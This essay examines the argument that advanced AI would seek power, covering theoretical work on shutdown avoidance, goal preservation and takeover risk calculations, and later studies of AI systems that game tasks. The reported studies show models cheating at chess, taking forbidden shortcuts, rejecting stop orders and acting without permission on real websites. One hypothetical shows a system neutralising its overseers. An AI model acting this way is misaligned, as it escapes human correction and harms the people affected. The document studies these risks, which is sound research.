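| The first position gives more power than the second if its lotteries | A system with a random goal is |
|---|---|
| include all of the second position's lotteries and some others | more likely to choose the first position |
| extend beyond the second position's lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose the first position |
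| include all of the second position's lotteries and some others, once we swap some outcomes | at least as likely to choose the first position as the second |
| extend beyond the second position's lotteries in every direction, once we swap some outcomes | more likely to choose the first position |

As an example of the second definition, suppose there are three outcomes. In the weaker position, a system can give any one of them a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. In the stronger position, it can raise that chance to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Any system that prefers some outcomes to others will do better in the stronger position, whichever outcome it likes best.

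A system may also take risks to gain resources and power. If it values only one of the three outcomes, raising the chance of that outcome from 60% to 80% justifies up to a one in four chance of losing everything, since three quarters of 80% is 60%.

Tarsney uses these results to support several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A system that no longer exists can bring about only one lottery, the one that follows if it does nothing. A surviving system could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Free information can't narrow a system's range, because the system can always ignore what it learns. This is closely related to a theorem of Irving John Good. Money, energy and computing power widen the range in almost every direction, although Tarsney warns that supposing they help with every possible goal is an idealisation.

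One party can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. People or systems compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### When power can't be compared

Most real choices involve giving something up, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. Tarsney proves that no one can rank every pair of positions by power and still predict which one a system with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

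Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a system can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of one half, leaving the others with one sixth each. The table shows the expected value of each position for two kinds of goal, along with what the system would get if it could choose the outcome.

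| Values of the four outcomes | Can rule one out | Can favour one | Can choose the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is worth 0, three are worth 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| One is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |

A system that is easy to please chooses the first position to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses the second for the best chance of the one good outcome. Unless we know something about which kind of goal is more common, we can't say which position a system would probably choose, even if we call one of them more powerful.

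The last column shows why Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of systems that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position serves any goal better, so there is no need to compare different kinds of power. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but a position very close to it would be almost as attractive.

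That doesn't mean every system would try to get absolute power. The easy-to-please system already gets the maximum value if it can rule out the bad outcome, so it has no reason to take a risk for more power. The hard-to-please system gets only 0.5 in its better position. Even if a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should try for absolute power whenever its chance of success is above 50%.

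Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and trying to gain more is risky and rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet private life. If AI systems end up in a similar position, we may not be able to predict much about what they will do from the fact that power is useful for many goals. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on premise 3, because the more easily a superintelligence could overcome human opposition, the more confidently we can predict that it would try to.

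## Does that reasoning show that a superintelligence would take everything?

It is easier to show that power would be useful for almost any goal than to show that a superintelligence would seize all of it. In his formal statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that because certain things would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim about usefulness from the claim about behaviour, and adds a third, stronger claim that the argument for a takeover needs.

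- Goal Realization: some things, such as power and resources, would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses his own attitude to money as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people don't find it appealing, not just because they would fail.

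Something can be useful and still not be worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help with most people's goals, but that few people try to become billionaires because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. Power would be worth having if it took no effort or risk to get, but that is also true of trivial things like birthday candles.

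One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow objects that a cost is something you don't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the system's desires. This objection is only partly convincing, because a system that wants paperclips can measure the cost of a new factory in the paperclips it could have made instead, and a better planner will usually give up fewer of them.

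The earlier arguments support different claims on Thorstad's list.

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's five shared goals | Goal Realization |
| The comparison with drivers who stop for fuel | Goal Pursuit, in modest amounts |
| Turner and colleagues' theorem | Goal Pursuit, for keeping options open |
| Tarsney's results | Goal Pursuit, and something close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if near-absolute power is within reach |
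| Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but only for systems that care little about people and gain by taking their resources |

The fuel comparison in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports only the conclusion that a superintelligence would take modest amounts of resources, because drivers buy a tankful of fuel without trying to take the oil field. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may want power and still not wipe out rival countries, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

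Even Goal Realization needs some care. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means raising the probability of reaching the goal, we have to say what we are comparing that probability with. Buying a lottery ticket makes you more likely to get rich than doing nothing, but probably less likely than investing the money.

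### Staying switched on is not taking over

Informal arguments have not persuaded many sceptics, which is one reason researchers turned to theorems. Thorstad concentrates on the theorem by Turner and colleagues because most later ones build on it. The theorem implies that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system was trying to do so.

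Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that such systems would tend to collect resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad looks for an argument to support this. Perhaps a system would take resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But removing people might close options too, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. And a system could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

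Turner and colleagues show that systems tend to seek power, meaning positions from which they can achieve more. That doesn't seem to show that a superintelligence would take everything, because this definition of power covers any kind of goal. A system that wanted to help humanity or save the whales would also prefer to be in a good position to do so.

Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that a system would take over. He accepts that the theorem would show this if the system believed it had to disempower humanity to avoid shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot had reached roughly that conclusion about its owner, whom it wanted to stop permanently. A system with well-hidden copies might have less reason to disempower humanity, so the answer depends on how else the system could protect itself.

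### Counting sheep

Thorstad also thinks that designers could easily fix the problem the theorem identifies. In the earlier example, a robot at a junction could shut down for good or enter a corridor leading to three other outcomes. Thorstad would replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the robot can move between freely but never leave. In these states, it does nothing except, say, count sheep.

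If Dreamland has ten states, the robot now has 13 possible outcomes, and ten of them are in Dreamland. We expected the robot to avoid shutdown because it does so under 18 of 24 rankings. By the same reasoning, we should now expect it to choose Dreamland, because it does so under ten of every 13 rankings.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible responses, and that both weaken their position. They could accept the result, in which case designers can make systems harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent system would see that all kinds of sheep-counting are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second response, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. The original result relied on that number when it treated shutdown as one state among many.

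The fix would probably not work on a real machine. A computer running Dreamland still needs electricity, and people can still unplug it, so a system that cared about its dreams would have the usual reasons to protect itself. This problem doesn't arise in the model because nothing outside Dreamland can affect a robot inside it. The difficulty about counting is more serious, because the number of outcomes depends on how finely a researcher divides up the world, and there are many ways to do that.

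### From possible goals to trained ones

Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn very little about a particular system's goal by counting possible goals. Suppose he sees an old lady waiting to cross the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. There are 24 ways to rank these four acts, and 18 of them put a crime first. That doesn't mean Thorstad has a 75% chance of committing one, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous, because his upbringing and character make most of those rankings very unlikely.

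Training also makes some goals far more likely than others. Nearly every arrangement of a thousand letters is gibberish, but language models write readable sentences because training strongly favours them. We can't apply a result about most possible goals to most trained systems without knowing which goals training favours, and the theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't model training.

Theorists have tried to close this gap. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper extends the result from perfect decision-makers to a broad class of imperfect ones, whose behaviour changes in a suitable way when their goal changes, but it still relies on counting goals. Krakovna and Kramár considered only goals compatible with a system's training, and argued that a system that learns one of them will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

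Krakovna and Kramár's approach is the best reply to Thorstad, because training can't show a system every outcome it will face. If several goals fit everything that happened in training but rank new outcomes differently, we can count only those goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) notes that the result is a mathematical argument, not an experiment, and that it assumes the system acquires some goal consistent with its training. The result also leaves open how likely each of those goals is. Thorstad expects a system that has learned a great deal about human morality to extend that knowledge sensibly, much as people do.

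Turner later had doubts too, worrying that the original paper misled people into treating optimal policies as a practical guide to what reinforcement learning produces. The mathematics was sound, but real training rarely finds an optimal policy, and a system rewarded in training doesn't necessarily learn to pursue reward.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow starts from assumptions more favourable to the argument for instrumental convergence. He grants that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would have desires, and that without careful planning we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what we could predict about Sia's choices.

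Given any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one involves seizing a power station and the other involves dancing. But when there are three or more plans, some are more likely than others to be her favourite. Gallow finds three such biases, where a bias means only that she is more likely to make a choice than if she had picked at random.

Sia is more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. The expected value of a plan that could end in many ways averages good and bad results, so it is usually middling. A plan with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad by her standards, and she picks the best plan. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three options have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

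She is also more likely to make choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires don't favour any of them in advance, there is a one in ten chance that she likes the first prize best, so nine times out of ten she waits.

Finally, she is often more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that with her present desires she could choose either of two prizes, but that new desires would make her choose the first. There are then three possible results, and in two of them she keeps her desires. If each result is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

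Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. To show that having more choices is different from staying alive, he lets Sia either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia who picks a complete plan and sticks to it will usually play, because more plans start with playing.

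The biases don't clearly favor getting rid of people, either. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to get rid of them depends on how they respond, which could make it less predictable than the alternatives. Getting rid of them might also leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. And even if Sia is more likely to choose one option than any other, she may still be unlikely to choose it. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

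### Does it matter how a system gets what it wants?

Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much she likes any other. Worlds also count as different if she reached them differently. If she takes over a power station and then calculates a trillion digits of pi, that is a different world from one where she calculates the same digits without taking over the station, so we can't infer how much she likes one from how much she likes the other.

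Tarsney's example with three possible results shows how much this matters. In it, a system can give its favourite result a 60% chance in the weaker position and an 80% chance in the stronger one. Suppose the system is poor in the weaker position and rich in the stronger, and can choose between them.

| What the system cares about | Chance that it chooses to be rich |
|---|---|
| Only the result | almost 100% |
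| The result and how it came about, with every combination valued independently | about 61% |

The 61% figure assumes that the six values are independent draws from the same bell curve. It reflects the kind of bias Gallow describes, since the rich position leaves less to chance, but it is well short of near-certainty.

Gallow defends his approach by saying that real choices include everything that happens, so we shouldn't rule out a machine that loves calculating pi and would rather not stop to seize the atoms in our bodies. That is fair, and Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is also a preference about how he gets his money. But people usually value similar worlds similarly, and a goal like making as many paperclips as possible ranks worlds by the result alone. If training tends to produce goals of that kind, Gallow's method greatly understates how attractive resources would be.

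In an online discussion, someone raised a related objection with Gallow, arguing that control over the future is valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most systems would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that competing biases affect power-seeking plans, and was not confident either way.

Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be alarming, so the exact probability may not matter much for deciding whether to worry. Gallow's results don't rule out such a chance, but they undermine Bostrom's stronger suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome, at least if its only support is that Sia is rational and has some desires or other.

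### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Gallow agrees with Bostrom that systems would often preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, think that instrumental rationality doesn't require even goal preservation, because it only requires agents to take the means to goals they currently have. An agent that has dropped a goal is no longer required to pursue it.

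A critic on LessWrong simplifies an example from *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting a blue wall and never finish. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops painting, and she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she has. According to Southan and colleagues, she has never been instrumentally irrational.

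The obvious reply is that she was irrational on the first day, because she wanted the wall to be blue, knew that it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button, and didn't press it. Southan and colleagues answer that it is normally irrational to leave yourself without the means to your goal, but not when the missing means is the goal itself, because you fail only after you have stopped having the goal. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking a necessary step towards a goal you have now, rather than in failing to reach it, and on the first day pressing the button was such a step.

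The critic seems to be right about any system that judges the future by its present goal. Suppose a system can make ten paperclips or ten cakes a day for two days, earns a point for each item that matches its goal, and could switch its goal from paperclips to cakes after the first day. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping that goal would earn 20 points and switching would earn 10, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, either choice would earn 20 points, so it has no reason to prefer one.

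Several commenters pointed out that a system of the second kind would have a reason to give itself a goal that is extremely easy to satisfy. Southan and colleagues don't predict this or any other particular behaviour. The defence offered in the discussion was that the paper denies only that giving up a goal is irrational. It accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and it leaves room for other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals, such as the way people build them.

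The timing problem therefore challenges the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but it is a much weaker objection to a forecast about systems that people train to finish long projects. It also doesn't affect the other items on Bostrom's list, because a system can use resources now even if its goals might change later.

### Goals that limit appetite

Another way to resist Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is to look for goals that would not lead a system to seek more than it has. Four kinds seem promising: goals the system can fully meet, goals with diminishing returns, goals with tight deadlines, and goals that forbid certain acts.

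Consider a system that controls 1% of the world's resources and is thinking about taking the rest. It succeeds with probability p, and if it fails it loses everything. An attempt is worthwhile if

p × (value of having everything) > value of having 1%

| How the system values resources | Attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Every unit counts the same | 1% |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | 10% |
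| Value grows with the tenth root of resources | 63% |
| 1% meets its goal with a probability of 99.9%, and having everything makes success certain | 99.9% |
| 1% is certain to meet its goal | never |

Diminishing returns weaken the incentive to take more resources but don't remove it. They make the system more cautious, because it has a lot to lose and each extra unit is worth less to it. It would still take anything it could get without risking or giving up anything, because more is still better. If the value of resources grows with their logarithm, having nothing is infinitely bad, so the system would never risk losing everything. But if a failed attempt would leave it with a hundredth of what it has now, it should try at any chance of success above 50%.

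A goal that the system can fully meet removes the incentive to take more only if success is certain. If the system has a little doubt, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, it can still gain a little by taking more. That gain is usually too small to justify a dangerous gamble, but the amount of doubt depends on how long the goal lasts. Suppose a system wants to keep one garden intact for a thousand years, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will destroy it. The garden then has only about a 37% chance of lasting. If controlling everything would make the garden safe, even a system that wants only this garden should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 37%.

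The table also shows why the limits work less well as premise 3 becomes more plausible. A system that is 99% sure of winning would attempt a takeover in the first three cases, and one that is 99.99% sure would also attempt one in the fourth.

A tight deadline can remove the incentive for slow projects. Gallow's example is a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so both would be irrational. This differs from the impatience Bostrom considered, because here the extra resources would arrive too late to help.

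But a deadline gives a system no reason to avoid quick harms, such as running people over on the way to the shop. In Russell's example, the cancer system gives everyone tumours because it is in a hurry. The deadline must also apply to everything the system cares about. If the system expects to fetch milk every morning for years, it has a reason to spend the afternoons acquiring things that would help, such as faster vehicles or the shop itself.

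If no gain can outweigh a prohibition, the system has no incentive to do the forbidden act, but a large enough gain can outweigh a finite penalty. Even under an absolute prohibition, the system can look for another way to get the same result, just as Omohundro's system, which is unwilling to edit its own code, might build a second program to do the work. Designers also have to decide how much risk to allow, because almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, and a system that refused every such action could do almost nothing. But if they allow risks below some level, the system can look for harmful plans that stay below it.

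Tarsney considers systems with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. This dislike could be arbitrarily strong, so we could no longer be certain that a system would choose any particular kind of power. But if we know nothing about a system's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so such systems might still lean towards power on balance. A prohibition is reassuring only if we have some reason to think that training has instilled it, and a model's understanding of human morality is not enough reason to think so.

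### An argument that doesn't count goals

Some arguments for instrumental convergence avoid Thorstad's objection to counting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with a given goal and show what an optimal plan for it would do. Tarsney's result about a position that is better in every direction covers almost every goal, so it doesn't matter which goals training makes more common. Both arguments still apply only if the system's situation has the right features.

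Clark starts from people's ability to override a system, by switching it off or changing its goal. If the system has to keep running to reach its goal, a possible override has an expected cost:

expected cost = chance of an override × loss if it happens

Suppose reaching the goal fully is worth 100 points, there is a 5% chance that people will intervene, and the system would lose 60 points if they did. The expected loss is then 3 points. Halving the chance of an intervention would reduce that loss by 1.5 points, whether the goal is paperclips or digits of pi. Diminishing returns would change the size of the loss, but it would remain above zero as long as the system always preferred more progress toward its goal.

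Clark says this argument avoids the part of Gallow's criticism that depends on how we choose random desires, because it doesn't use random desires. It also doesn't need the bias towards survival that Gallow says is missing. Switching a system off after five years sets back a goal that takes ten years to reach, so the goal itself gives the system a reason to keep running.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must treat its goal as settled, so that it doesn't expect an override to correct its goal or its mistakes. The goal must not depend on the welfare of the people who hold the override. And the system must have consistent preferences that a single score can represent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing systems with incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown, and Clark accepts that the argument doesn't cover such systems.

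The system's response to the override depends on how much each option would set back its goals. It could remove the people who can override it, but it could also comply with them, influence them, or make itself so useful that they never want to intervene. If every way of reducing the chance of an override loses more than the 1.5 points it saves, the system will accept the risk.

Clark applies this even to a system that correctly values human welfare. Such a system would have no reason to kill everybody, since that would destroy what it values, but it might still want to stop people from overriding it. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of eight billion people, and 800 of them can override it. If everyone's welfare is equal, then even completely ruining the lives of those 800 to control them would reduce the total by only a ten-millionth. The system would do it if it expected to gain more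 than that by avoiding interference. People could then live comfortably and still appear to be in charge, but never be able to use their authority.

This conclusion depends on adding up welfare person by person, and on the harm being limited to the overseers the system controls. A system that gave enormous weight to self-government, or to the worst-off person, could reach a different answer. Clark also has to convert between human welfare and success at the goal, and admits to assuming the conversion rate rather than deriving it from evidence.

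In Thorstad's terms, Clark gives a good argument for Goal Realization: fewer overrides would help with any goal that meets the conditions. An argument for Goal Pursuit must show that an action's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and an argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit must show that the action would permanently end human control. Clark concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size, and that researchers disagree about how common systems with settled goals will be.

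A system that is unsure of its goal can instead have an incentive to leave people in control. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of doing people 10 points of good and a 10% chance of doing them 50 points of harm. Going ahead is worth 4 points on average. If people would stop the plan only when it was bad, letting them decide would be worth 9 points, so the system would do better to leave them in control. But this requires people to judge well. If they also stopped 60% of the good plans, letting them decide would be worth only 3.6 points, and the system would do better to go ahead without giving them the chance to stop it.

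## Do today's AI systems behave as the argument predicts?

Thorstad mainly objected that the theorems count possible goals, when we need to know which goals training produces. Researchers can now study trained systems directly. Language models can run programs, use websites and work on a task for hours, so an experimenter can give a model an ordinary goal, leave a useful but forbidden shortcut within reach, and see what the model does.

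These experiments test for two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system scores well on its assigned goal by means that its designers didn't intend. In power-seeking, a system seeks survival, resources or freedom from oversight because they help it achieve its goal, as premise 5 predicts. There is much more evidence of specification gaming than of power-seeking.

### Cheating at chess

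In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told language models to win against a strong chess engine. According to the summary in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), models that were losing manipulated the game or disabled their opponent to force a win.

This resembles Russell's cancer example on a tiny scale, since the models' goal mentioned winning but not playing fairly. It is weaker evidence for premise 5, because disabling a chess engine helps with very few goals and gives a model nothing it could use after the game.

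*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess study as a single toy setting and tests models in eight. In one, the model plays a salesperson who can reach the quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise a set of articles, one of which is missing, and knows that a program will check only the format of its answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the missing article.

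Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two of Anthropic's Claude models did so least often.

One setting comes close to testing self-preservation. The model sorts a user's email, which includes a colleague's suggestion to replace the user's email assistant with a better one. The researchers compare how often the model hides this message with how often it hides a similar one about a different assistant. A model that hides the first more often appears to be protecting its own position. But this setting wasn't among the three with the highest average rates, which were an easy coding task, a quiz and the sales job.

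### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching an objective, so it might produce the habits that premise 5 predicts. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A second language model judges whether each answer contains reasoning that pursues instrumental goals.

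In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, saved at different points in its training. The model first learned to imitate examples, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check.

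| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate ended at less than half its starting level, whereas it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily strengthened such reasoning. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% at the end.

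The fall from 25.0% to 11.8% is a difference of only ten tasks, from 19 to nine. The height of the peak is also doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the original one on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The experimenters also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. Reinforcement learning often makes models' reasoning longer, so some later answers may have hit the cap before describing what the model would do.

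InstrumentalEval also measures only what a model writes. As Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge, a model can write an argument for avoiding shutdown without having any lasting goal of staying on.

By contrast, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased cheating. They compared four pairs of models, with each pair made up of a model before and after training that included reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in the larger OLMo model, the same one whose instrumental reasoning became less common.

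Both results make sense if this training teaches a model to get a high score by any means the checker accepts, without giving it a general interest in survival or resources. Gaming also rose by 301% on coding tasks but only 43% on others, which suggests that the models were partly repeating habits from their training problems.

### Taking a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a better test of premise 5 because it lets models act and varies whether a forbidden act is useful. It covers ten models and seven office-style computer tasks. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is running out. The model can cut costs and ask for an extension, or it can take money from another team without approval. Other shortcuts include interfering with a scheduled shutdown and using an account with more privileges.

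Each model did each task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. A program checked what happened on the computer, so the main result didn't depend on another model's judgment. The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 17% of the time and accounted for two thirds of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

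The conditions are more informative than the overall rate. The table gives results for seven of them, with 210 attempts in each.

| Condition | Attempts with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
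| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is good evidence that usefulness matters, because the models had permission in both conditions. Their behavior was instrumental, meaning that they took other people's money or extra privileges to help finish the job, not for the sake of having them.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records supported the explanation that the model was trying to finish its task, the model had tried the official route first. Faced with the same budget shortfall, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and wrote that finance could sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Models in the chess study were in a similar position, since they had little chance of beating the engine by playing fairly.

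Adding a sentence that called the task critical made almost no difference to how often the models broke the rules, which is harder to fit with the argument. A system that weighed the value of its goal against the rules should break them more often when the goal matters more. The models may not have weighed the two this way, or the added sentence may not have changed the value they gave the task.

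GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut, which is encouraging, but each made only 168 attempts. A model that takes the shortcut once in every 56 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of never taking it in 168. A model that takes it once in every thousand attempts would have about an 85% chance, and would take it about a thousand times in a million similar tasks.

### Gaining access and refusing to stop

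Azarm and colleagues looked for power-seeking with less prompting. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs that they could finish without extra access. Each model did ten runs of ten consecutive jobs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs. A language model flagged power-seeking in 51 jobs, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all jobs.

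The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 5.6% may still be too high, because Gemini often started later jobs on its list without being asked, apparently out of confusion. The judge flagged every run in which the experimenters explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, so it could at least detect blatant cases.

In some runs, the instructions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. A strong drive to survive should have made the models seek power more often under this threat, but the rate of flagged power-seeking was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% without it. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which openly went back to repair earlier failures when its score was too low. This was a form of self-preservation, though it mostly involved doing the assigned work better.

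A more worrying result came when the experimenters sent a security alert during a run, with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its job. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Omohundro's chess robot would refuse too, but for a different reason. These models said they suspected that the message was forged. Claude pointed out that the code had appeared in its earlier instructions, where an intruder might have read it. The experimenters had no way to send it a message through the more trusted system channel.

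So the refusals don't show that the models wanted to keep running. Earlier shutdown experiments had a similar problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that models often sabotaged shutdown in a simple mathematics test, but that later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and prompt wording. The refusals still matter for safety, because an operator who urgently needs to stop a system is no better off if it refuses out of suspicion.

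The judge also flagged power-seeking more often in longer jobs, with a rate of 8.7% in those that took 16 to 20 steps, against 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. Gemini's confusion may explain some of this difference. If the rest is real, low rates on short tasks could be a poor guide to what models will do on projects lasting weeks.

### Incidents on real systems

Some evidence comes from events that nobody designed as tests of instrumental convergence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data and bypassed limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

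Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case, which gained it nothing beyond completing the exercise. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

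Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The office tasks produced the same pattern when routes were blocked. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access in all its internal tests.

Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four incidents it had examined in September, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. These runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, unlike most of the experiments.

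The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this recklessness, meaning that the model kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

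Mythos 5 also looked for a way to pay for something it needed. This is the closest of these cases to the resource acquisition that Bostrom predicted, because nobody had told the model to find money, and it needed money only as a step in the task. But it looked for only enough money for one purchase, and when it couldn't pay, it found a free alternative.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to hide evidence or coordinate with other copies. A search of about 481 million records found no other incident of similar severity. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Newer models therefore don't always behave worse, though Anthropic had changed their training and was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour.

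Mythos 5 also caused trouble in a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases.

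Excessive persistence doesn't explain every case. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. In earlier experiments with invented scenarios, models took actions involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. These results suggest motives beyond the assigned task, but protecting another model is different from gathering resources, and the blackmail scenarios put models under unusual pressure.

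### What would count for or against the argument?

These results support the claim that AI systems sometimes use unintended and harmful means that help with an assigned goal. They give much less support to the claim that systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. No model in these studies kept gathering money, computers or access to use on later tasks.

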